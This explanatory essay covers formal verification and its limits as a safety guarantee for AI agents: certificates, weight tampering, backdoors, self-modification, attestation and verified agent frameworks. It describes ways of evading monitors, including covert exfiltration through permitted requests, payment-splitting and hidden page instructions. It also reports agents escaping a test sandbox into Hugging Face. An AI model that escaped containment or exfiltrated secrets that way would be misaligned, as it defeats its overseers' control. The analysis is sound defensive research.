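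Organisations can reduce the shared causes by choosing approvers who have different employers and managers and use separate equipment. In February 2025, hackers stole about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although several people had to approve the transfer. The hackers had altered the approvers' web interface so that each of them saw a routine transaction. An agent that writes the only briefing its approvers read could similarly mislead all of them at once, so their votes cannot be treated as independent unless they have another source of information.

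## Proofs about one set of weights, and what happens when the weights change

A proof about a neural network with particular weights assumes weight integrity, meaning that the running network still has those weights. If the weights change, the network becomes a different model, and the proof doesn't apply to it. Earlier approval doesn't apply either, because even honest, well-informed approvers can vouch only for the model they examined.

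### What a certificate proves

A neural-network certificate is a proof that a network with stated weights keeps its output in a safe range for every input in a stated region. A region usually contains infinitely many inputs. To cover them all, a verifying program starts from the range of each input value and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each number the network computes, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

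In one of their examples, there are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The network computes

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂

and then adds them to get z = y₁ + y₂. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so a quick method that treats them as independent puts z between −4 and 4. A more careful method keeps track of the formulas. Since x₂ cancels out, z = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. If the safe range is −3 to 3, only the careful method can certify the network, although the network is equally safe either way.

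Real networks also contain units that switch on only above a threshold. An exact verifier has to consider each one both on and off, so the number of cases can double with each unit. Exact verification is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network.

### How large a network people can verify

The largest network in the 2026 neural network verification competition had 138 million weights, the same number as the largest a year earlier. It was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program proved all 18 properties set for this network. The properties concern small changes to photos that might lead the network to misclassify them. Some of them allow a change to a single pixel, and others allow changes to every pixel, according to *The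 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. One benchmark used transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, and the winner proved 123 of its 200 properties. Another program reported proofs of all 200. But the benchmark would be unlikely to expose a program that wrongly reports proofs, because its creators had removed the cases in which they could find a counterexample.

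Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors and computed bounds for a network with about 1.07 billion weights. That network had only one hidden layer and served as a test of memory use. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about eight billion weights in 32 layers.

Text is also harder to handle than images. Small changes to a photo form a simple region because each pixel varies within a range. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A proof is feasible only if the inputs have some structure the verifier can use, such as a fixed pattern they all follow.

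The verifiers are part of the trusted base. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence. The winner gave one such answer out of more than 3,000. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, gave none. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

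Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round results. Ladner and colleagues note that the outcome of a case very close to the limit may depend on the software that runs the network. A certificate that holds by a very narrow margin can therefore be wrong about the running network even if every weight is correct.

### How much change a margin allows

A certificate can still hold after small changes to the weights if the output stays well inside the safe range. In the example, z never exceeds 2 and the limit is 3, so the margin is 1. Suppose the four weights that produce y₁ and y₂ change, and the sizes of the changes add up to t. Each of these weights multiplies an input no larger than 1, so z moves by at most t. The network stays safe if t is at most 1.

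In general,

tolerance = margin / sensitivity

where sensitivity is the most that the output can move per unit of total weight change. A margin of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 50 allow a total change of 0.2/50 = 0.004.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) proves a result of this kind for classifiers, where the margin is the correct label's lead over the runner-up. The theorem covers one input at a time, so a certificate for a whole region needs the smallest margin and the largest sensitivity in that region. The simple ratio applies when one adds up the sizes of the changes. If one instead measures the straight-line distance between the old and new weights, the denominator has an extra factor of √2.

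Computers store a weight in a kind of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. The effect of flipping a bit depends enormously on which one it is:

| Change | Total change in the weights | Within a tolerance of 0.004? |
|---|---|---|
| The last digit bit of one 32-bit weight of 0.5 flips | 0.00000006 | Yes |
| Someone rounds 17 weights near 0.5 to a common 16-bit format | Up to 0.0042 | Not guaranteed |
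| Training moves each of 138 million weights by a millionth | 138 | No |
| The top exponent bit of one 32-bit weight of 0.5 flips | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ | No |

A change beyond the tolerance voids the certificate but does not necessarily make the network unsafe. The formula assumes that every change pushes the output in the worst direction, which rounding errors rarely do. Sensitivity estimates also tend to be too high, because a common method multiplies together a limit for each layer. If each of 30 layers can at most double a disturbance, the product is about a billion, and a margin of 0.2 allows a total change of only 0.0000000002.

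### How weights change against the owner's wishes

Attackers can flip bits deliberately by running a program that disturbs memory cells it has no permission to write to. *GPUHammer* (2025) did this on an Nvidia graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large AI models, and reduced the accuracy of models by up to 80%. It produced only about 16 flips per gigabyte, and error-correcting memory was an effective defence.

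That defence now looks weaker. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards with error correction off. Error correction can repair a single flip in a small block of memory, but they also found 387 double flips that it could only detect and two triple flips that it could not detect. On a card with error correction on, they caused about one unrepairable error an hour, which crashed the card. They also showed that an attacker could gain full control of the system.

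A crash stops the agent, which is acceptable if stopping is safe. An undetected flip is worse, because the agent keeps running on weights that nobody has verified. The attacker must already be able to run programs on the same processor, and the results cover only cards with GDDR6 memory. The largest AI data centres mostly use chips with a different type of memory, so the figures may not apply there.

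Anyone with a copy of the weights can also train the model further. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine defences meant to stop a version of Llama-3.1-8B from relearning dangerous biology. The protected models scored 20% to 34% on a test of such knowledge. At one training setting, 23 to 70 steps were enough to raise their scores to between 61% and 64%.

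An attacker can poison the training data with examples that teach a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase. The weights then contain this behaviour before anyone writes a proof about them. The proof is still valid, but it may not cover inputs with that phrase.

Planted behaviour can also stay dormant until someone compresses the model to save memory. Evans and Tanner show that one form of compression can activate such behaviour, even when planting it left the full-size model as accurate as before. A company could therefore verify the full model and unknowingly deploy an unsafe version of it. The tolerance formula offers some protection, because compression that changes the weights by less than the tolerance cannot switch the output on the inputs the certificate covers.

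If someone steals an agent's weights, the owner's copy is unchanged, so a proof about it still holds. But the thief can retrain the stolen copy, and the proof does not cover the retrained version. A constraint such as "this model never helps anyone build a weapon" therefore depends on keeping the weights secret as well as on protecting one running copy from tampering. No general test can determine whether an altered copy is still safe, as the undecidability results show.

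### Making a model slow to retrain

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot technically prevent retraining, but they might make it slow. Training reduces a model's error in many small steps. Where the slope of the error changes sharply, a long step overshoots, so the step size can be no more than about 1/L, where L measures the greatest curvature. Under standard assumptions, the number of steps that the best slope-following method needs in the worst case grows with the square root of L, so increasing L 10,000 times would require about 100 times as many steps.

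Rosati and colleagues designed a method called SpecDef that increases the curvature without changing the model's answers. As a simplified example, a network that computes 2x could be replaced with one that computes 2,000x and then multiplies by 0.001 in a final layer. The answer is the same, but it is now a thousand times more sensitive to changes in the last weight. SpecDef takes under 15 seconds to alter ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights.

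Researchers hoped to guarantee a minimum number of training steps for anyone trying to make the model harmful without ruining its other abilities. A safety proof could then assume a limit on the attacker's training budget instead of assuming that the weights stay unchanged. SpecDef slows ordinary retraining, which helps against people who weaken a model's safeguards by accident. But the paper also proves that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training with only linear growth in the model's size. This limit applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing training.

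In the toy version, the slowed network computes the same answers as the original, so an attacker who knows how to find an equivalent network that trains easily can avoid the slowdown. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch, or to train another model on this one's answers. Rosati and colleagues conclude that better protection will require methods that do something other than slow training down.

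### When the agent changes itself by learning

If an agent keeps learning after the proof is complete, it changes its own weights even without an attacker. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, had three small language models improve themselves over 500 training steps. The models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at the start and about 70% to 75% at the end. The training rewarded success at tasks and did nothing to preserve refusals.

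One response is to require every update to pass a check, but the chance of an error in the check grows with the number of updates, just as the chance of a violation grows with repeated use. If each update carries an independent 0.1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 updates is 63%. The risk per update therefore has to shrink fast enough that the sum over all updates stays small.

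A gate this strict may block useful updates too. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Arsenios Scrivens considers a gate that judges each update by some of its features. Suppose the gate gives each update a score, and that safe updates score one standard deviation higher on average than dangerous ones. Raising the pass mark keeps out more dangerous updates, but it keeps out safe ones as well. If the scores follow bell curves, the trade-off is:

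| Chance that a dangerous update passes | Chance that a safe update passes | Safe updates that pass, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | About 18,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.009% | About 87 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0002% | About 2 |

Scrivens proves that if the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵖ, for any p above 1, the chances of passing a safe update also have a finite sum. The gate therefore accepts only a finite number of improvements on average, even if it runs forever. The theorem requires the scores of safe and dangerous updates to overlap. One exception is a risk that shrinks like 1/(n ln² n), whose sum is also finite but converges so slowly that the gate might go on accepting improvements indefinitely.

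A second theorem covers those exceptions over any fixed number of updates. With a million updates and a total risk of 1, the gate can pass at most about 87 safe ones, as in the table's middle row, while a gate that proves each accepted update safe might pass about 500,000. A total risk of 1 is also high, because if all million updates were dangerous, the chance that at least one would pass would again be 63%.

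The figure of 87 depends heavily on how well the gate can tell the two groups apart. If their average scores were six standard deviations apart, a gate with the same one-in-a-million risk would pass about 89% of safe updates. Scrivens reports separations of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in three systems, far smaller than the separation used in the table. Other systems may be easier to judge, though, and the theorem would no longer apply if the gate's tests kept improving without limit.

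The alternative gate uses the tolerance formula and accepts an update only if the new weights lie within margin/sensitivity of weights that already have a proof. Each accepted update then adds no risk. But the tolerance limits the total change from the proven weights as well as the size of each step. With a tolerance of 0.004, eight updates of 0.0005 in the same direction use it up, and the ninth needs a new proof. A gate can therefore accept many updates without allowing much improvement.

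Scrivens tried this gate on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, by training a small add-on with 147,456 adjustable numbers. The gate accepted 35% of the safe updates and none of the unsafe ones. That result relied on an estimate of the sensitivity, and the guarantee fails if the true value is higher. With proven limits on sensitivity, the method worked only for systems with up to 17,408 adjustable numbers.

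Liu and colleagues avoid adding up risks in a different way, by comparing each new version with the original model instead of the previous version. They look for a "safety circuit", a set of fewer than 2% of the model's internal features that appears to produce its refusals. During training, a penalty called the anchor loss discourages changes in the circuit's activity. Their theorem states that if the anchor loss is at most ε, the average refusal rate differs from the original by at most

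C√ε

where C is a constant that depends on the model and the circuit. If C were 1, a loss of 0.0001 would allow a change of one percentage point. If C were 100, the same loss would allow a change of 100 points, and the bound would be vacuous.

The bound is conditional because a penalty does not guarantee that the anchor loss will fall below any particular level, so developers have to measure the loss. The bound also requires that the weights affect refusals only through the circuit, an assumption the theorem does not list. If training left the circuit untouched and changed only the final layer, which turns internal features into words, the anchor loss would be zero, but the model could stop refusing altogether.

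Liu and colleagues treat the circuit's role as a hypothesis, which they tested on 520 harmful requests that they had not used to find the circuit. Anchored models also kept more of their refusals in the experiments. This is good evidence that the circuit matters, but further training could still create a route around it. The bound also applies to an average, so a drop of one percentage point across 520 requests could mean that the model now always answers five requests it used to refuse.

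### Checking that the right weights are running

An operator can also freeze the weights and check that they haven't changed by using a hash function to compute a fingerprint of them, the same kind that Qin and colleagues use for an agent's mandate. With a good 256-bit hash, a random change has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of leaving the fingerprint the same. This check is stricter than the certificate requires, since it also rejects harmless changes. An agent that learns needs a new fingerprint after every update, and a new proof whenever its weights move beyond the tolerance.

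But a memory fault after the check would go unnoticed. A remote customer also has to trust the computer that reports the fingerprint, because an attacker who controls that computer could make it report the right fingerprint while running another model.

Hardware attestation is a way to make such a report trustworthy. A chip takes the fingerprint of what it loads, then signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer has built in. The customer can verify the signature from anywhere. Weight integrity then rests on premises about cryptography and chips:

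P(wrong weights run unnoticed) ≤ P(fingerprint collision) + P(forged signature) + P(stolen key or faulty chip) + P(change after the check)

The manufacturer must now also be competent and honest. Designers usually treat the first two terms as negligible, but recent news is a reason to examine the second. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

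The announcement names no algorithms, and the companies are not publishing their methods. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

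Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) takes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

The companies did not mention attestation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the findings affect the signatures that chips use. Standard hash functions are probably safe, because a serious flaw in them would also have affected one of NIST's post-quantum standards, which builds its signatures entirely from them. Signatures are a greater concern because many chips in service use older methods, and a manufacturer may be unable to replace a method that is built into the hardware.

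If there is a 1% chance that an attacker knows a shortcut for forging signatures, the chance of a forged signature is about 1%, even if a random guess has only a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of producing a valid one. To avoid relying on attested weights, the operator needs a proof that holds for any weights.

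## The verified agent framework: every effect must pass the checked interface

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) give such a proof for the agentic framework, the ordinary software that reads a model's output and carries out the file operations, payments or messages it requests. They treat the model as a source of arbitrary actions and prove that the framework never carries out one that breaks a stated policy. They compare this to a nuclear reactor whose control rods drop by gravity when active control fails, so shutdown does not depend on the reactor working properly.

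The framework checks each action when the model requests it, and the proof concerns one fixed program. Nobody has to predict what the model will do, so the undecidability results do not rule this out.

Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a language in which programmers write code and proofs about it together. They represent the model as a procedure that returns an action but has no body. Because Dafny has no code showing how the procedure chooses, it accepts a proof only if the proof covers every action the procedure could return. The result therefore holds whether the model works as intended, a malicious web page has hijacked it, or an attacker has replaced its weights.

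### Matching the program to a simple design

The core of the proof is a refinement argument, which shows that a complicated program does only what a simple, safe design allows. Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues used the same method in *IronFleet* to verify distributed systems, in which several computers have to act as one.

For example, an agent may be allowed to write files only in the folder /work. In the design, a location is a list of names, such as (work, report.txt). If the list begins with "work", the agent writes the file, and otherwise it does nothing. The program is more complicated because it receives paths as text, in which ".." means "go up one folder", so it has to resolve each path before checking it. It also keeps a log and counts its steps.

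The proof has four parts:

1. The design obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. Either the location is inside the folder and the write is allowed, or nothing happens.
2. The program and the design start in matching states, with no files written.
3. Whenever their states match and the program responds to an action, the design can respond to the same action with a matching effect, and the new states match too.
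4. If the design's effect obeys the policy, so does the program's matching effect.

For part 3, the steps match up like this:

| Path the agent asks to write to | What the program does | What the design does |
|---|---|---|
| /work/report.txt | Writes the file | Writes to (work, report.txt) |
| /work/drafts/../report.txt | Resolves the path to /work/report.txt and writes the file | Writes to (work, report.txt) |
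| /work/../payroll.txt | Resolves the path to /payroll.txt and refuses | Nothing |

The states match at the start and after every step, so any run of the program has a parallel run of the design with the same actions. Every step of the parallel run is safe by part 1, so the program's run is also safe by part 4.

Suppose the programmer forgets about ".." and checks only that the text begins with "/work/". Given the path in the last row, the program overwrites the payroll file while the design does nothing, so Part 3 fails and Dafny rejects the proof.

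The proof still succeeds if the design makes the same mistake of defining "inside the folder" as "begins with /work/". The program then matches the design, and the theorem is true but does not protect the payroll file. The policy in Moon and Varshney's example has this form because it requires each path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If the test compares characters, as its name StartsWith suggests, a path containing ".." would pass unless other code resolves it first. The same is true of a symbolic link, an entry inside the folder that points to a file elsewhere.

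### The PocketFlow proof and its empty clause

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs an agent as a graph of steps and uses the result of each step to choose the next. The verified version accepts four kinds of action. Its policy requires the agent to read files only in the workspace folder, call only approved tools, and stop after a set number of steps. Dafny translated the verified code into Python. In tests with both permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program recorded only permitted ones.

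Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. Moon and Varshney ran them on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny checked each route through the graph in at most 2.5 seconds.

When an AI system writes the specification, one danger is that the specification demands nothing. Moon and Varshney took two precautions. The step that wrote the safety property normally could not see the program's code, so it could not simply describe whatever the program already did. Each specification also had to pass three tests:

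- Dafny can read it and finds no type errors.
- The proof fails when its main content is removed. If it still succeeded, the specification would be asking for nothing.
- The proof fails when an AI model plants a plausible mistake in it.

Every specification passed, but one had an empty clause. The document agent was supposed to read only approved documents, but the template for safety properties had no place to record documents, only file reads and tool calls. Without access to the code, the AI writer used the list of tool calls to stand for documents, so "every tool call is approved" came to mean "every document is approved". For comparison, Moon and Varshney also gave the writer the code. This agent made no tool calls, so the writer left the list empty. That made "every tool call is approved" automatically true, and nothing in the specification restricted which documents the agent could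 read.

The tests missed this because they check a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also testing that every clause concerns something that can happen. That test would have caught the empty list, but not an effect that no clause covers.

### What replaces the premises about weights and motives

Flipped bits, retraining and planted behaviour therefore make no difference to this proof, and the agent need not be uncertain, impatient or rewarded for deferring. (A stolen copy that runs elsewhere is still out of the framework's reach.)

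Other premises take their place. An effect that the operator wanted to prevent can still occur in three ways, so

P(unwanted effect) ≤ P(it bypasses the interface) + P(the policy allows it) + P(the rest of the trusted base is faulty)

The first term concerns complete mediation, the requirement that every effect pass through the checked interface, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. A developer can break it with one line of code by adding a tool that opens its own network connection. A fault in the operating system can break it too. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in Linux for nearly a decade and could give an ordinary program full control of the machine. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, which restricts the whole process at a lower level. Sandboxes themselves are usually audited by people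 rather than proved correct.

The second term depends on how much the interface lets the agent do. PocketFlow's policy checks tool names, so if the approved list includes a tool that runs any command, the agent can do whatever that tool can do. Moon and Varshney accept that the guarantee then reduces to the tool's own. This seriously limits the guarantee for coding agents, which usually need to run commands. The policy is also only as trustworthy as the people who can edit it, even if they have to sign every change.

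Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, but all three probabilities can rise with capability, because a better agent is better at finding gaps. In 2026, OpenAI agents left the sandbox where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (InfoQ, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved*, 2026). Nobody had formally verified that sandbox, so the break-in does not refute any theorem, but it is strong evidence against assuming complete mediation without checking it.

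Still, this premise has an advantage over premises about a model's goals, because engineers who find a gap in ordinary code can see why it exists, close it and prove that the new version matches the design. Nobody can yet do the same for a model's goals.

### Two designs that rely on a description of the action

Two other 2026 proposals also leave the model out of the proof. Both assume complete mediation, and each makes a further assumption about how the system describes an action to the program that checks it.

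In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent must submit each action as a structured form. A fixed program translates the form into logic, and a solver checks whether the action is consistent with the current state and a list of safety rules. In one test, an agent could transfer at most 500 in total and tried to evade the limit by splitting a large payment. Three transfers of 200 would bring the total to 600, so the solver finds a contradiction at the third and blocks it. The guardrail stopped every attack in this test and blocked no legitimate sequence, while a guard that checked each payment separately often let the split payments through.

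The added premise is faithful translation, meaning that the action does exactly what its logical form says and nothing else. This is a demanding premise because the solver checks only whether a safe outcome is possible. Suppose the agent has already transferred 480 and requests another 15, and the translation leaves open a bank fee of between 0 and 10. A fee of 3 would bring the total to 498, so the solver approves the transfer. If the real fee is 8, the total is 503, which is over the limit. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that each action has a single determined result. Where the result is uncertain, the solver should look for any possible outcome that breaks a rule and block the action if it finds one.

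Wu and colleagues also assume that the agent cannot alter the rules. They acknowledge that if the people who write the rules forget one, an agent can exploit the omission while remaining "mathematically compliant".

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) consider agents that test websites for weaknesses in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*. Such an agent has to attack its client's site but nobody else's. In their example, the contract lets the agent contact only the client's web addresses, use only GET and HEAD requests, which normally fetch information without changing anything, and make at most 10,000 requests. If a page on the site contains hidden instructions to send the findings to evil.com, the monitor blocks the request because the contract doesn't allow that address. A short proof shows that the whole sequence of permitted events satisfies the contract, because the monitor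 lets an event through only if the contract allows it given everything that has happened before.

The framework also assumes observability, which means that every real effect must reach the monitor before it happens, with a correct description. This rules out some obvious places to put the monitor. A monitor inside the operating system that inspects encrypted traffic can detect which server the agent contacts but not whether the request is a GET, so it cannot enforce that part of the contract unless it receives the request before encryption.

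David and colleagues prove their result for a mathematical model of the monitor and leave the enforcement software to others. Moon and Varshney go further, with a proof that covers code Dafny can translate and run.

### Where bugs in verified systems have been found

How often do such premises fail in practice? The best evidence comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16:

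| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not rule out carrying out a duplicated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | An incompatible library could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A user of Verdi could put a line break in a request and so slip in an extra command |

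The absence of protocol bugs is impressive, because unverified systems of this kind have many. The 16 bugs were concentrated in components that are typically only a few hundred lines each, while the systems total about 108,000 lines. Several came from a false assumption about the network. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data.

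Three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues looked mainly at source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. But their finding is relevant to agent frameworks, which also consist of a verified core and unverified code that connects it to the world. The risk is greater in the code that carries out approved actions than in the code that reads the model's output. If the code that reads the output misreads it, the core receives a different action, and the proof covers every action. That code is dangerous only if the model can make it do something else, such as run the output as a program. The proof does not protect against errors in carrying out an action after the core approves it. If the framework approves a file name and then pastes it into a system command, a name containing a semicolon could start a second command, much as the line break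 did in Verdi.

Developers can test these small components thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The published assumptions of seL4 are an example of a mature trusted base. Its developers assume the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They also assume that no device misuses direct memory access, which lets hardware such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty or malicious device could overwrite seL4, so complete mediation has to hold in the hardware as well as the software.

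### Shrinking the trusted base

A trusted base can shrink. seL4's trusted base once included the compiler, which turns source code into machine code. On some types of processor it no longer does, because an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the source.

With AI, this kind of work takes much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so no amount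 of testing could establish this.

The limits matter for anyone who builds an agent framework on these libraries. The proofs cover only the code that the test programs reach. A library can also return a wrong answer without crashing, such as by reporting that a forbidden path is inside the permitted folder. The proofs also assume mathematical models of Linux and a RISC-V processor, but most servers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code.

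In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports what the two companies believe is the first machine-checked proof to cover a complete run of a Linux program on an x86 processor, the type in most servers. The proof includes the standard C library built into the program. PocketFlow's proof stops at the Dafny code, so its users have to trust both the Dafny compiler and the software that runs Python. Users of a framework with a proof at the level of machine code would not have to trust either.

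Larger frameworks can also have race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. For example, a framework might check that a path leads to a file in the permitted folder, and another program might then replace that file with a link to the payroll before the framework writes to it. Moon and Varshney's proof does not rule this out, because their model of PocketFlow leaves out simultaneous operations. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and obtained 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus consider the fixes valuable but caution that finding bugs this way does not show that the remaining code is correct.

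### Harm through permitted actions

Even with perfect mediation and no bugs, an agent can do harm through actions the policy allows. The file-writing agent may write anything in /work/report.txt, including a false safety report that persuades an engineer to open the wrong valve. Moon and Varshney state that truthfulness, deception and manipulation are outside the scope of their theorem, because the framework checks the type of action and does not interpret the text. A proof that also covered the engineer's decision would need a limit on persuasion, like the bounds for an agent in a sealed room.

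Other programs can also execute text that the agent writes. Suppose a server runs every script in /work each night, and the agent writes a script there that deletes the company's backups. The write obeys the policy, but the deletion never passes through the agent's interface. One could call this a failure of complete mediation or a badly written policy, but either way the developers would have had to know about the nightly job to prevent it.

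Permitted requests can also carry secrets. In the website-testing example, the contract allows 10,000 requests to the client's addresses, and the agent chooses which address to contact each time. If it uses one address for 0 and another for 1, it can send a 256-bit encryption key in 256 requests to anyone who can watch the traffic. It may need fewer, because the monitor's description of a request leaves out the part of the web address that names the page, and the whole key would fit there. David and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover information hidden in permitted requests.

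The same omission means that a harmless type of request can have a harmful effect. GET requests are supposed only to fetch information, but on a badly built website, fetching a certain page may delete a customer's account. The monitor would let the request through because its type and address are both allowed. To prove that no account will be deleted, the monitor's designers would have to model how the website, which lies beyond the interface, responds to each request.

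## The guaranteed safe AI proposal: a model of the world good enough to prove things in

Most harm happens well beyond an agent's interface, in factories, laboratories and other people's computers. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model those places too, in an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. An AI system proposes an action, such as a new setting for a valve, and the action goes ahead only if a separate program can show that its consequences will be acceptable. This check doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system chose the action.

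The approach has three parts. The world model describes mathematically what each action would lead to. The safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which results are acceptable. The verifier proves that an action meets the specification, or gives an upper limit on the chance that it does not. The guarantee can therefore cover outcomes, such as the temperature of a tank, while a verified agent framework covers only the agent's requests.

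Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but bridges rarely face an opponent searching for their weak points, as a safety constraint on an AI agent might.

### How strong each part can be

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. A high grade may be very hard to reach.

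| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | Top levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none. 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: a learned set of causal models, which people test against known science. 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics. 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
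| Specification (0–7) | 0: none. 1: the intuitions of human judges. 2: ordinary language that an AI system interprets | 3: handwritten rules for a few simple properties. 4: logical rules in which neural networks recognise things such as "a person" | 6: handwritten rules for comprehensive safety. 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none. 1: improvised tests | 4: automated attacks on the system. 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has missed. 9: a sound bound on the chance of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

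Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level in one part does not make up for a low level in another. For example, a level-10 proof about a level-1 simulator shows only what would happen in the simulator.

World models at level 5 suit constraints that do not depend on the outside world, such as "the agent writes only in its own folder". The proof about PocketFlow is close to this level. Few constraints against physical harm are of this kind, so most applications need a model of that world. They also need a specification that still matches people's judgement of harm once a capable system optimises against it.

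Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote that paper, set out a stronger programme in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, every sensor, memory device and processor would come with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and will reveal any tampering. A sensor that detected tampering would erase its secret keys. Engineers would then build larger systems from these parts and derive each system's proof from the proofs for its parts. Where possible, they would also replace neural networks with ordinary programs that do the same job and are easier to verify.

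This programme covers hardware because attackers have broken into systems with verified software by exploiting physical weaknesses in the chips. But even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

### What the UK programme has delivered

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024. Dalrymple designed its programme and led it at first. The budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. According to Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build agreement that powerful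 AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

Much of that plan has changed. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a project to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved the project's £18 million budget into tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so fast that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

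ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The first round had funded nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), and ARIA let them finish. ARIA said the programme had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this had proved wrong. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

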